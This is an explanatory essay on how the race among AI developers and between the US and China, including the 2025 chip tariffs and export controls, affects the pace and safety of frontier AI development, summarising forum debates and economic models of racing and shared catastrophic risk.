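# The AI race, chip tariffs and the US lead: effects on the speed and safety of AI development

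## The argument and what is needed to follow it

In an artificial intelligence (AI) capability race, companies or states gain by developing more powerful AI before their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete this way for customers and investors, and politicians in Washington often describe the United States and China as being in a race too. Some people who study the risks of AI think that this rivalry brings advanced systems sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely. On that view, anything that makes AI chips more expensive, including a tariff, might delay those systems. It might also cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which some of the people who most fear a catastrophe want it to keep.

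### The dispute of spring 2025

In early April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs, or taxes on imports, on goods from most of the world. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, listed a rate of 32% for Taiwan and a rate for China that climbed to 145% as the two governments retaliated against each other. Many countries then had their rates held at 10% for 90 days. The Taiwanese rate looked especially important for AI because Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. War on the Rocks had pointed out in December 2024 that tariffs would hurt production because of this reliance.

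Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune on 7 April that AI watchers were relieved the tariffs exempted semiconductors, but added that data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, contain a great deal of other imported hardware. According to TIME's *How Trump’s Tariffs Could Make AI Development More Expensive*, the exemption covered chips only as standalone products, and most chips reach the United States inside servers, which the tariffs did hit. On 11 April the administration exempted a range of electronics, including Nvidia's computers, from some of the new taxes on Chinese goods. By that Sunday, according to Benedict Evans's newsletter *13 April 2025* (2025), the commerce secretary was suggesting that this exception might not last and Trump was denying that it was an exception.

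A commenter on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI catastrophe, predicted that the tariffs would very likely cause China to win the AI race. When another reader did not see the connection to trade, the commenter replied that data centres and chips would cost much more, lenders would be financially weaker, and AI companies with little protection from competitors would lose their funding. The commenter also expected Taiwan to stop respecting American limits on chip sales to China if the United States kept its tariffs on Taiwanese goods so high.

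Similar warnings appeared elsewhere. Goldman (2025), in *How Trump's tariffs could fuel China's AI push*, reported the fear that the tariffs would prove a "massive gift" to China. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, argued in *AI, not Tariffs, is the Future of U.S. Economic Dominance* that a trade war would slow the progress that could make American factories unbeatable. The policy analyst Adam Thierer worried more about customers than about chips, and predicted that the European Union would turn to Chinese models such as DeepSeek and shut American ones out. His comment was reproduced in *AI #111*, an April 2025 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

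Mowshowitz, who signs his posts Zvi, returned to the subject in May in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025). He accused the government of throwing away a race it claimed to put first by raising trade barriers against allies, discouraging foreign researchers from coming, and letting advanced chips go to countries from which they would leak to China. He disagreed with anyone who ranked beating China above keeping humanity in control of its future, but wrote that people who did so should at least try to win.

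Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found this bizarre. He asked why anyone who fears advanced AI should urge the government to race better, when racing is the opposite of what international cooperation needs. He compared Zvi to the engineer in an old joke about the French Revolution. The executioners free a priest and then a drunkard because the guillotine jams, and the engineer, next under the blade, tells them what is wrong with it. Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Zvi. Zvi thinks that nobody should build superintelligence soon, but he was writing for readers who want the United States to build it first, and showing them that their own goal called for keeping chips away from China.

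Thane Ruthenis went further than Ngo and welcomed some of the damage. In a comment under the same post, Ruthenis sorted the ways the US government could hurt its own AI industry. Ruthenis considered measures that speed up other countries without slowing the United States, such as OpenAI giving its models away, plainly bad, and measures that slow only the United States, or everyone, "great". Even slowing the United States while speeding up others could be good, because Ruthenis thinks China prefers to follow and has little wish to race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Ruthenis would rather have about three more years than the chance that American companies turn out to be more careful. Ruthenis gave some weight to the opposing argument that a later ban on dangerous research is easier to enforce if the West keeps control of chips and other inputs,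 but would still give up that advantage for a few more years. Ruthenis still considered tariffs bad economic policy, calling them terrible for the world overall.

Much of the argument depends on China being content to follow rather than lead in AI. A commenter called sanxiyn immediately challenged this, replying that DeepSeek's models contained real innovations and that its founder had described the company as an attempt to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. If sanxiyn is right, chips that the United States loses could go to a rival that wants to lead.

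An earlier forum post, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, imagines how a trade war could delay AI. It borrows its technical assumptions from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of April 2025 in which AI surpasses people within a few years, and changes only the politics. The trade war grows into a second Great Depression, data centre deals collapse, and the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers there destroy the main chip factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Building replacements takes more than four years, so superhuman AI does not arrive this decade. The author did not think this the most likely future and called the word "optimistic" partly a joke. The tariffs trigger the crisis, but most of the delay comes from the depression and the loss of the factory, so the story gives little support to the idea that a tariff alone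 would delay AI by years. It also gives some reason to doubt that poorer companies will be more cautious. As its share price falls, the leading American developer releases a new model months early to reassure investors, and the model is less well aligned than its predecessors.

### The chain of claims

The people in this dispute were arguing about several claims at once, and it helps to pull them apart:

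- Rivalry makes developers reach more powerful AI sooner.
- Speed and rivalry make developers less careful, which raises the chance of a catastrophe.
- Dearer chips slow AI progress in the country whose companies pay the higher price.
- Slower progress in the United States shrinks its lead over China.
- A US lead improves the odds that advanced AI will be safe. (Ruthenis doubts this; others treat it as obvious.)

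Both camps of 2025, those who feared the tariffs would help China and those who hoped they would allow a few more years, assumed that the tariffs would slow American AI. They disagreed about the value of a US lead. People in the industry were less sure that the tariffs would slow anything. In February 2025, when the tariff on semiconductors was still only a threat, the head of PwC's semiconductor practice told TIME that tariffs were "more of a blip" than a strong headwind, and a data centre executive said that nobody was really changing plans. These were early guesses, but if they were right, the tariff's effect is too small to provide extra time or to end the US lead.

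Each claim could be false even if the others were true. Companies might build at the same pace for profit alone, even without rivals. A developer in a hurry might still be careful, because customers avoid unreliable products; Zvi argues that, at today's low levels of alignment and security work, doing more would help the United States compete. Higher chip prices might change little if developers can afford them, or if the limit is how many chips factories can make. The US might keep its lead through a slowdown if China slowed just as much. And a lead doesn't improve safety unless the company or government that holds it uses it to slow down.

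A smaller US lead could also affect the race, and two commenters under Zvi's post disagreed about how. Ruthenis expected it to calm the race, since American companies would stop talking up a contest they thought they would lose. StanislavKrym feared that if both countries had similar computing power, neither could slow down without an international deal. So even someone who is confident that tariffs narrow the gap still needs a view on how rivals behave when they are close.

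### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training these models and running them for users requires compute, which consists of chips, data centres and electricity. An AI chip is a processor suited to this work, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the contest into compute, models and applications, which are the ways people use the models. This division is useful because a country can be far ahead in one area and barely ahead in another. Alexander put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, a much larger margin than anyone claims for the models. A chip tariff affects compute first, and models and applications only later and perhaps weakly.

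A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated level, such as doing AI research without people. Careful forecasters define the level exactly and give probabilities. In *My AI Opinions*, for example, Alexander estimates how long it will take AI to go from handling nine in ten knowledge work jobs to clearly outdoing the best human minds in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than four, and 75% that it takes less than ten. A policy "buys time" if it moves such a distribution later. Three extra years would be a large gain to someone who expects dangerous systems in four years and a modest one to someone who expects them in thirty.

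Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In this argument, a catastrophe is a loss of control over AI or a comparable disaster that harms everyone, including the winner of the race. In most arguments about military or commercial rivalry, by contrast, the winner benefits.

The word "race" can mislead because it suggests a finish line. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's national AI plan, says in *The Bitter Lessons* that he does not love the plan's title, *Winning the Race*. He would call the situation an unbounded competition in technology, science and economics, though he thinks the intuition in favour of arriving first is probably correct.

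A lead is the time that a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Because that time lies in the future, analysts use past releases to estimate it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, studies models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. He takes a model's score on a common index and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat it. The lag is the number of days since then. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. A lead measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, when it drops. Raschka notes that the measure also excludes private models, with which companies may have reached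 the same scores earlier.

### Tariffs and export controls

Newspaper accounts often treat tariffs and export controls as two weapons in one trade war. For AI they work on opposite sides.

A tariff falls on buyers in the country that imposes it. If an American company imports a $1 million server from Taiwan under a 32% tariff, and the seller does not cut its price, the company pays $320,000 to the US government. A company that installs the same server in Malaysia or the Gulf does not pay the tariff. The tariff therefore raises the cost of compute in the United States. Elsewhere the cost stays the same, or even falls if Americans buy less and sellers look for other customers.

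An export control restricts sales to a foreign buyer. The main example in spring 2025 was the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell it in China. *AI #111* passed on an estimate that pending Chinese orders, worth $16 billion, came to about 1.3 million chips, each some 20% faster at running finished models than the H100, a more famous Nvidia chip that the United States did not allow China to buy. That week the administration had reportedly shelved a plan to restrict the H20. To Mowshowitz this was the wrong way round: the government was taxing the trade that American AI depends on and permitting the one trade that it needed to stop. (The administration restricted the chip days later, and reversed itself again that summer.)

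Treating tariffs and export controls as one policy can lead to odd conclusions. In his May post, Zvi complained that a newspaper essay by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu did this by discussing China's reaction to tariffs and its progress under chip restrictions as if they were one subject. Someone who only wants to delay dangerous AI, no matter who builds it, has reason to prefer whatever slows the leader, and a tariff might do that. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead should prefer export controls, which target China and leave the frontier roughly where it was. Zvi wants both a slower frontier and a wide American lead, so he can oppose the race and still demand that the chips stay out of China.

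### The situation in December 2026

American companies have the most capable AI models. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among the public models that Raschka compared. By his measure, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Estimates of the gap vary with the model and the test. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a few months may contain more progress than they did when the forum writers weighed years of development time against the US lead. The tax they argued about has also changed, since the chip tariff of January 2026 exempts chips imported for US data centres.

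## How rivalry makes developers go faster

A company with no competitors would still have reasons to build more powerful AI quickly, because customers pay for better models and a dollar earned this year is worth more than a dollar earned in five years. Competition adds two more reasons. First, whoever gets there first may win something that would otherwise go to a rival, such as the largest share of the market or a military advantage. Second, each competitor considers only the loss of its own future when deciding how fast to go, even though a catastrophe would destroy the others' futures too.

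The prize works as it does in any business. If three companies are chasing the same contract, each gains from being a month early, but together they gain nothing because one of them would have won it anyway. The shared hazard is more like pollution. Suppose a company can finish a month sooner by adding one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. It gets the whole benefit of the extra month but bears only a third of the expected loss.

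### Gan's three labs

Gan (2026) quantifies both forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs (developers of frontier AI). They enter the takeoff period with AI that automates machine learning engineering and leave it with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. A lab can use it to serve customers, to do capability research (training stronger models) or to do safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each lab chooses only how to divide the rest between customers and capability research.

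In this model, using an AI system of a given capability carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries more. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks for every later system. A lab that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, exposed to the monthly risk. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

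In Gan's model, when the three labs race, each puts half of its compute into capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a joint limit that sets the same research share for all three, a share of 0.06% maximizes the companies' combined value. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Research can still grow under this limit because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, a lab would have almost 3,000 times the compute it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire starting compute. Gan leaves out what everyone else would gain from earlier AI or lose in a catastrophe.

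The two paces differ so much because a racing lab demands far more safety in return for waiting. Gan measures this with the cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period and is close to the probability of catastrophe when risks are small. Under the joint limit, another month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by 0.083, about 33 times as much. Impatience for the money accounts for 0.0025 of that, the shared hazard for 0.005 and the prize for 0.075. The prize need not go automatically to the first lab to arrive. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

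The prize and the labs' neglect of part of the hazard multiply each other's effects, so the share of the difference in catastrophe probability that the prize explains depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize stops rewarding speed while the labs still count only their own part of the hazard, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, close to the joint limit of 6%. If the labs instead start by counting all the hazard that their own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the probability falls to 33%, and the prize explains only the remaining fall to 6%. Gan reports both orders and their average, and repeats the exercise for a world in which racing at full speed is less dangerous.

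| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a joint limit | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the difference due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the prize, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

So the prize is the larger force if AI is very dangerous, and the shared hazard is slightly larger if the danger is moderate.

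More labs make the race faster. In Gan's model, two labs each put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the takeoff period lasts about 28 months. Four labs each put in 95%, the most that the fixed safety share allows, and finish in under 15 months with an 81% chance of catastrophe. This result depends partly on how Gan counts danger. If every additional lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, each lab may slow down once there are more than three, although total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates. Gan also gives each new lab a full stock of compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed stock of resources among the firms and also find that more firms make the race faster.

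In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the joint limit without anyone forcing them to. They would all work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead or improve its chance of the prize by going faster. A lab that did more research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it could no longer keep the gain from speed while passing most of the harm to others. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

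### Where the numbers come from

These figures are assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses them only "for the sake of example". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published that set of proposals in August 2026. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of what the companies are worth at the end.

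The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan starts from labs that put half of their compute into capability research and works out how strongly the prize must reward an early arrival to make them choose that share. Any other reason real labs put so much into research, such as hope of revenue or their founders' ambitions, would therefore be counted as part of the prize. Gan acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely determines how much of the pressure on a lab comes from the prize. The model still supports a more modest finding that, if the danger is as high as 75%, impatience and the shared hazard are together too weak to explain labs going that fast.

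The model fails for some plausible takeoff periods. When the period is shorter than about 13 months, no prize makes 50% a stable choice. The same total danger is concentrated in fewer months, and each month becomes so risky that a lab does better by either almost stopping capability research or doing as much of it as possible. The forecasts that Gan cites for the takeoff period have medians of 9 to 18 months, so some of them fall below this threshold. If the pull of the prize stays at its original strength, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into capability research.

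The model also fails to fit when the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would then push the labs past 50%, even with no prize. In surveys that Gan mentions, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but someone who believes them hardly needs a prize to explain a fast race.

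### A disaster that strikes everyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025, revised 2026) argues that the danger of AI may not hold competitors back the way fear of retaliation has held back nuclear powers. Tan considers two countries that are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy it takes the whole prize if the AI is aligned, but if it is misaligned, both countries suffer the disaster, whichever of them deployed it.

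Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, deploying it costs 10, it has an even chance of being safe, and each country loses 1,000 in a disaster. The leader expects to gain 50 from the prize, spend 10 and lose 500 to disaster, for a total of -460. The follower gets no prize and expects the same loss of 500, so leading is better by 40. If the disaster were ten times worse, the totals would be -4,960 and -5,000. Leading would still be better by 40, because a country expects the same loss from disaster whether it leads or follows. Both countries would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave them at zero, but a country that thinks its rival is about to deploy does not have that option.

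Tan's "suicide region" covers the cases in which leading beats following even though deployment is a bad bet. In the example, these are the cases in which AGI is worth between 20 and 1,020 to the winner, or between 20 and 10,020 with the tenfold disaster. A worse disaster therefore leaves the temptation to go first unchanged but makes giving in to it a mistake in more cases. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that refrains from striking can expect to survive. The disaster then counts only against striking, so a bigger one deters more.

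Fear can even make a country develop AI faster. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Leading then also cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, a gain worth 100 in the original example and 1,000 in the tenfold one. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If they reason this way, a limited AI accident that made everyone more afraid might not slow the race and might even accelerate it.

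In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on balance. Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, explained to the school (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if a country waits, its rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and no more safely. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a different assumption in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, built at the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one, and the extra danger exists only if at least one of them accelerates. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 more than arriving second, and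 accelerating against a rival at normal pace raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 20. If the shared danger lowers its expected payoff by more than 20, the country does better to stay at the normal pace as long as its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, the danger exists regardless, so the country does better to accelerate too.

In this model, restraint and racing can both be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Tan's result therefore applies only to a race that each side believes nobody will leave. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, also concludes that adding shared risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. In Gan's model, danger slows even racing labs somewhat, because a lab's own research adds to the hazard and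 the lab takes part of that increase into account.

Tan's other strong assumption is that the follower gets nothing. If the follower could expect a quarter of the prize, the temptation to lead would begin at a value of 40 instead of 20, and with an equal split it would disappear. Followers do well in today's market, where the best open-weight model can win many customers despite being about three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. A winner-takes-all prize is easier to imagine at the end of the takeoff period. Tan also expects the pressure to ease when a leader learns from reliable monitoring that its rival is far behind, and to return as a sprint when the rival gets close. This gives some support to people who want a wide US lead.

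### What companies did

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019. They returned for meetings about the threat to Google's $149 billion search business and approved plans for more chatbot features in the search engine, according to the Deccan Herald. In response to the threat, Google started dozens of projects to build generative AI into its products, The Decoder reported. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

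Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*. The company deliberately held the model back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that releasing it could have pushed other companies to rush out models without proper safety checks, and that the decision had a commercial cost, NDTV reported. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

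Google and Anthropic already had chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, and rivalry made those chatbots available to the public sooner. But the argument about catastrophe concerns how soon the technology exists, so earlier release is only limited evidence for it. Spending is a better sign of the pace of development, and it responded more slowly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $31 billion on property and equipment in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. It spent $53 billion in 2024.

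In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a fraction of the price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". Within days it released o3-mini and made a reasoning model free to use in ChatGPT for the first time. But OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so R1 may have influenced the decision to offer free access more than the release date. Soon afterwards, Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the race to AGI, according to Abraham and colleagues. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper on its training, but this openness didn't calm its competitors. That doesn't refute Gan's result, which applies only if every lab publishes.

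The biggest spending plans of that month came before R1 or too soon after it to be a response. In early January, Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, one day after R1 came out. Investors at first took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had still announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion over the year. A cheaper foreign competitor did not make them cut back, but it is hard to show that it made them spend more.

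In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) compared it with the one that ChatGPT had caused at Google three years earlier. Nine days after her article, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The timing suggests that competition sped up the release, but Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that OpenAI denied the code red had set the date. The company said it had been building the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks.

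The alarm also slowed some projects. In his memo, Altman told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising so that they could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). In Gan's terms, OpenAI was moving people and compute towards a product for its customers, which may not have made capability research any faster.

### What governments did

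Governments have used the race as a reason to spend money and remove rules. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The Trump administration cancelled President Biden's main AI safety order on its first day in office. In its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, it told federal agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and to speed up permits for data centres. In 2024 China set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) state fund for its chip industry, and in February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

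Private investment was much larger in the United States. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. Faster permits could affect the pace of AI more than subsidies do, because they let companies use money they already have. It is hard to know how much the race caused any of this. An administration that dislikes regulation would probably have removed some of these rules without a Chinese competitor, and talk of a race is a convenient way to defend a decision made for other reasons.

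### Profit, secrecy and duplicated work

Much of the spending would probably have happened without a foreign rival. Except for R1, the shocks described above came from American companies competing with each other for customers. Google would still need to defend its search business even if China stopped developing AI. The sums at stake are also large enough to attract investment by themselves. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy.

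Profit might not produce the same speed without rivals. A company that already earns a lot from search has little reason to release a chatbot that might replace search, and Google released Bard only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot, and a monopolist that learned this would have invested more too. The record doesn't show how much of Google's response came from rivalry and how much from the prospect of profit. Gan's model can't separate the two either, because its labs get no benefit from the revenue they earn along the way.

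Rivalry can also slow a field down. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. After ChatGPT's release, Google became more secretive. Papers on language models could need repeated reviews by senior staff, and some researchers left because of the restrictions, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. When a finding stays inside one company, the others have to rediscover it, and the compute they spend doing so does not advance the frontier. Dividing chips among several companies also limits how large a model any of them can train.

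Gan's model leaves out the waste from duplicated work. In the model, each lab has its own full stock of compute, and three labs that share all their findings advance no faster than one lab alone with the same research share. In reality, a single project that controlled all the American chips might have less reason to hurry and still be faster than three companies with a third each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude instead that a divided industry moves faster, because the competing firms in their model shift resources from safety to speed. Which effect is larger depends on how much work the labs duplicate, and their secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to judge.

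## How rivalry makes developers less careful

A developer that wants to go faster can buy more chips or skip work that slows it down. Testing a model takes time, safeguards cost money, and a company that finds a serious problem may have to delay a release or retrain the model. The labs in Gan's model cannot save time this way, because the share of compute they spend on safety research is fixed. In an older, simpler model, developers choose only their level of safety.

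### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability (its skill and resources) and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

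A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. At enmity 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − L. Its expected payoff from winning is just under s − L, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. It therefore does better by overtaking when s − L > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the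 second team a reason to overtake, because a lower one would add danger without any benefit. That level is L/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The risk falls to 60% at enmity 0.5 and to zero at enmity 0.2. At enmity 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves the second team with nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, giving it an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. Both teams would prefer that everyone chose complete safety. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the second team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could then win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8.

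A company has high enmity in this sense if it expects to lose its whole market to the winner, and low enmity if it expects to do well in second place, whether or not it hates its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half of its prize to causes that all the teams value as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, that cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. The teams have to believe that the winner will keep its pledge, which might be hard to enforce against a company with the most powerful AI in the world.

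### More teams and more information

Teams do not usually know in advance how large the lead will be. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw each team's capability at random, between 0 and a maximum that is the same for all. If the maximum is high, the teams usually differ a lot in capability, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

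| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race closer. When all capabilities are public, the average capability gap between the best two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Extra teams also add danger when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. A team suffers from its own lower safety only in the races it would have won anyway, which is half of them with two teams and a fifth with five. A small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount with two teams or five, so more rivals give it more reason to make the cut.

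Information adds danger because close rivals learn that they are close. In the table's first column, two teams that know nothing choose complete safety. If they learn each other's capabilities, then in three races out of four they find that they are within 1 of each other, and the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead. In the remaining quarter, the leader learns that it is far ahead, but it cannot increase its safety because safety was already complete without the information.

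Adding teams can lower the risk, though, if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Publishing capabilities can also help when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the risk is 89% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are known, because a friendly second team lets the leader be fairly safe even with a tiny lead.

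Gan's labs would slow down if they published all their findings, but the same openness could be dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it would make the teams equally capable, and equally capable teams with any enmity take no precautions. The models differ because Gan's labs can get ahead only through research, which publication would share, whereas Armstrong's teams can still win by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues think that sharing discoveries might also build trust and so lessen enmity, which would reduce the danger.

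The model assumes the sharpest possible conflict between speed and safety, in which every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. In practice, some safety work also makes AI more useful. Each team chooses only once, so it cannot respond to a rival during the race or earn a reputation for care. The model also leaves out customers and regulators.

### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while unsafe work is free and faster, for example at speed 1.5. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that destroys its earnings, and customers may find out about its methods and refuse its product for that round. Developers share some income in every round, and whoever finishes first also takes a large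 prize. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers that compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

When the prize is large and close, the income along the way hardly matters. Two developers finish together and split the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe. The unsafe pair takes two-thirds of the time, so it earns 1.5 times as much per round if it avoids a setback. The pair therefore does better by being unsafe if the chance of a setback is below 33%.

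Safe work spreads by itself only when the risk of setbacks is much higher, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it competes against a safe one. Against one opponent of each kind, a safe developer wins half a prize in total, while an unsafe one wins one and a half prizes and does so 1.5 times as fast. Before setbacks, the unsafe developer therefore earns 4.5 times as much, so safe work spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78%.

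Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off working safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely, so a rule that requires safety helps them. They do not need the rule above 78%, and it makes them poorer below 33%. The range in which the rule helps is wider when there are more developers, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one that beats the rest.

If the prize is far off, the income in each round matters more than winning it. Safe developers then do well, especially if customers often discover unsafe work, and developers can be too cautious. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when a setback is unlikely. A regulator would therefore need to know both how dangerous unsafe work is and how close the prize is.

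Their measure of welfare counts only the developers' earnings. By that measure, they find that leaving developers alone is better when the chance of a setback is 30%. That may be reasonable if the setback is a failed product, but hardly anyone outside the industry would accept it if the setback were a catastrophe. They also tried spreading the harm among the developers in the race, which didn't change their conclusions for a short race but still left out the public. Their warning about harmful regulation therefore applies better to ordinary product failures than to catastrophes.

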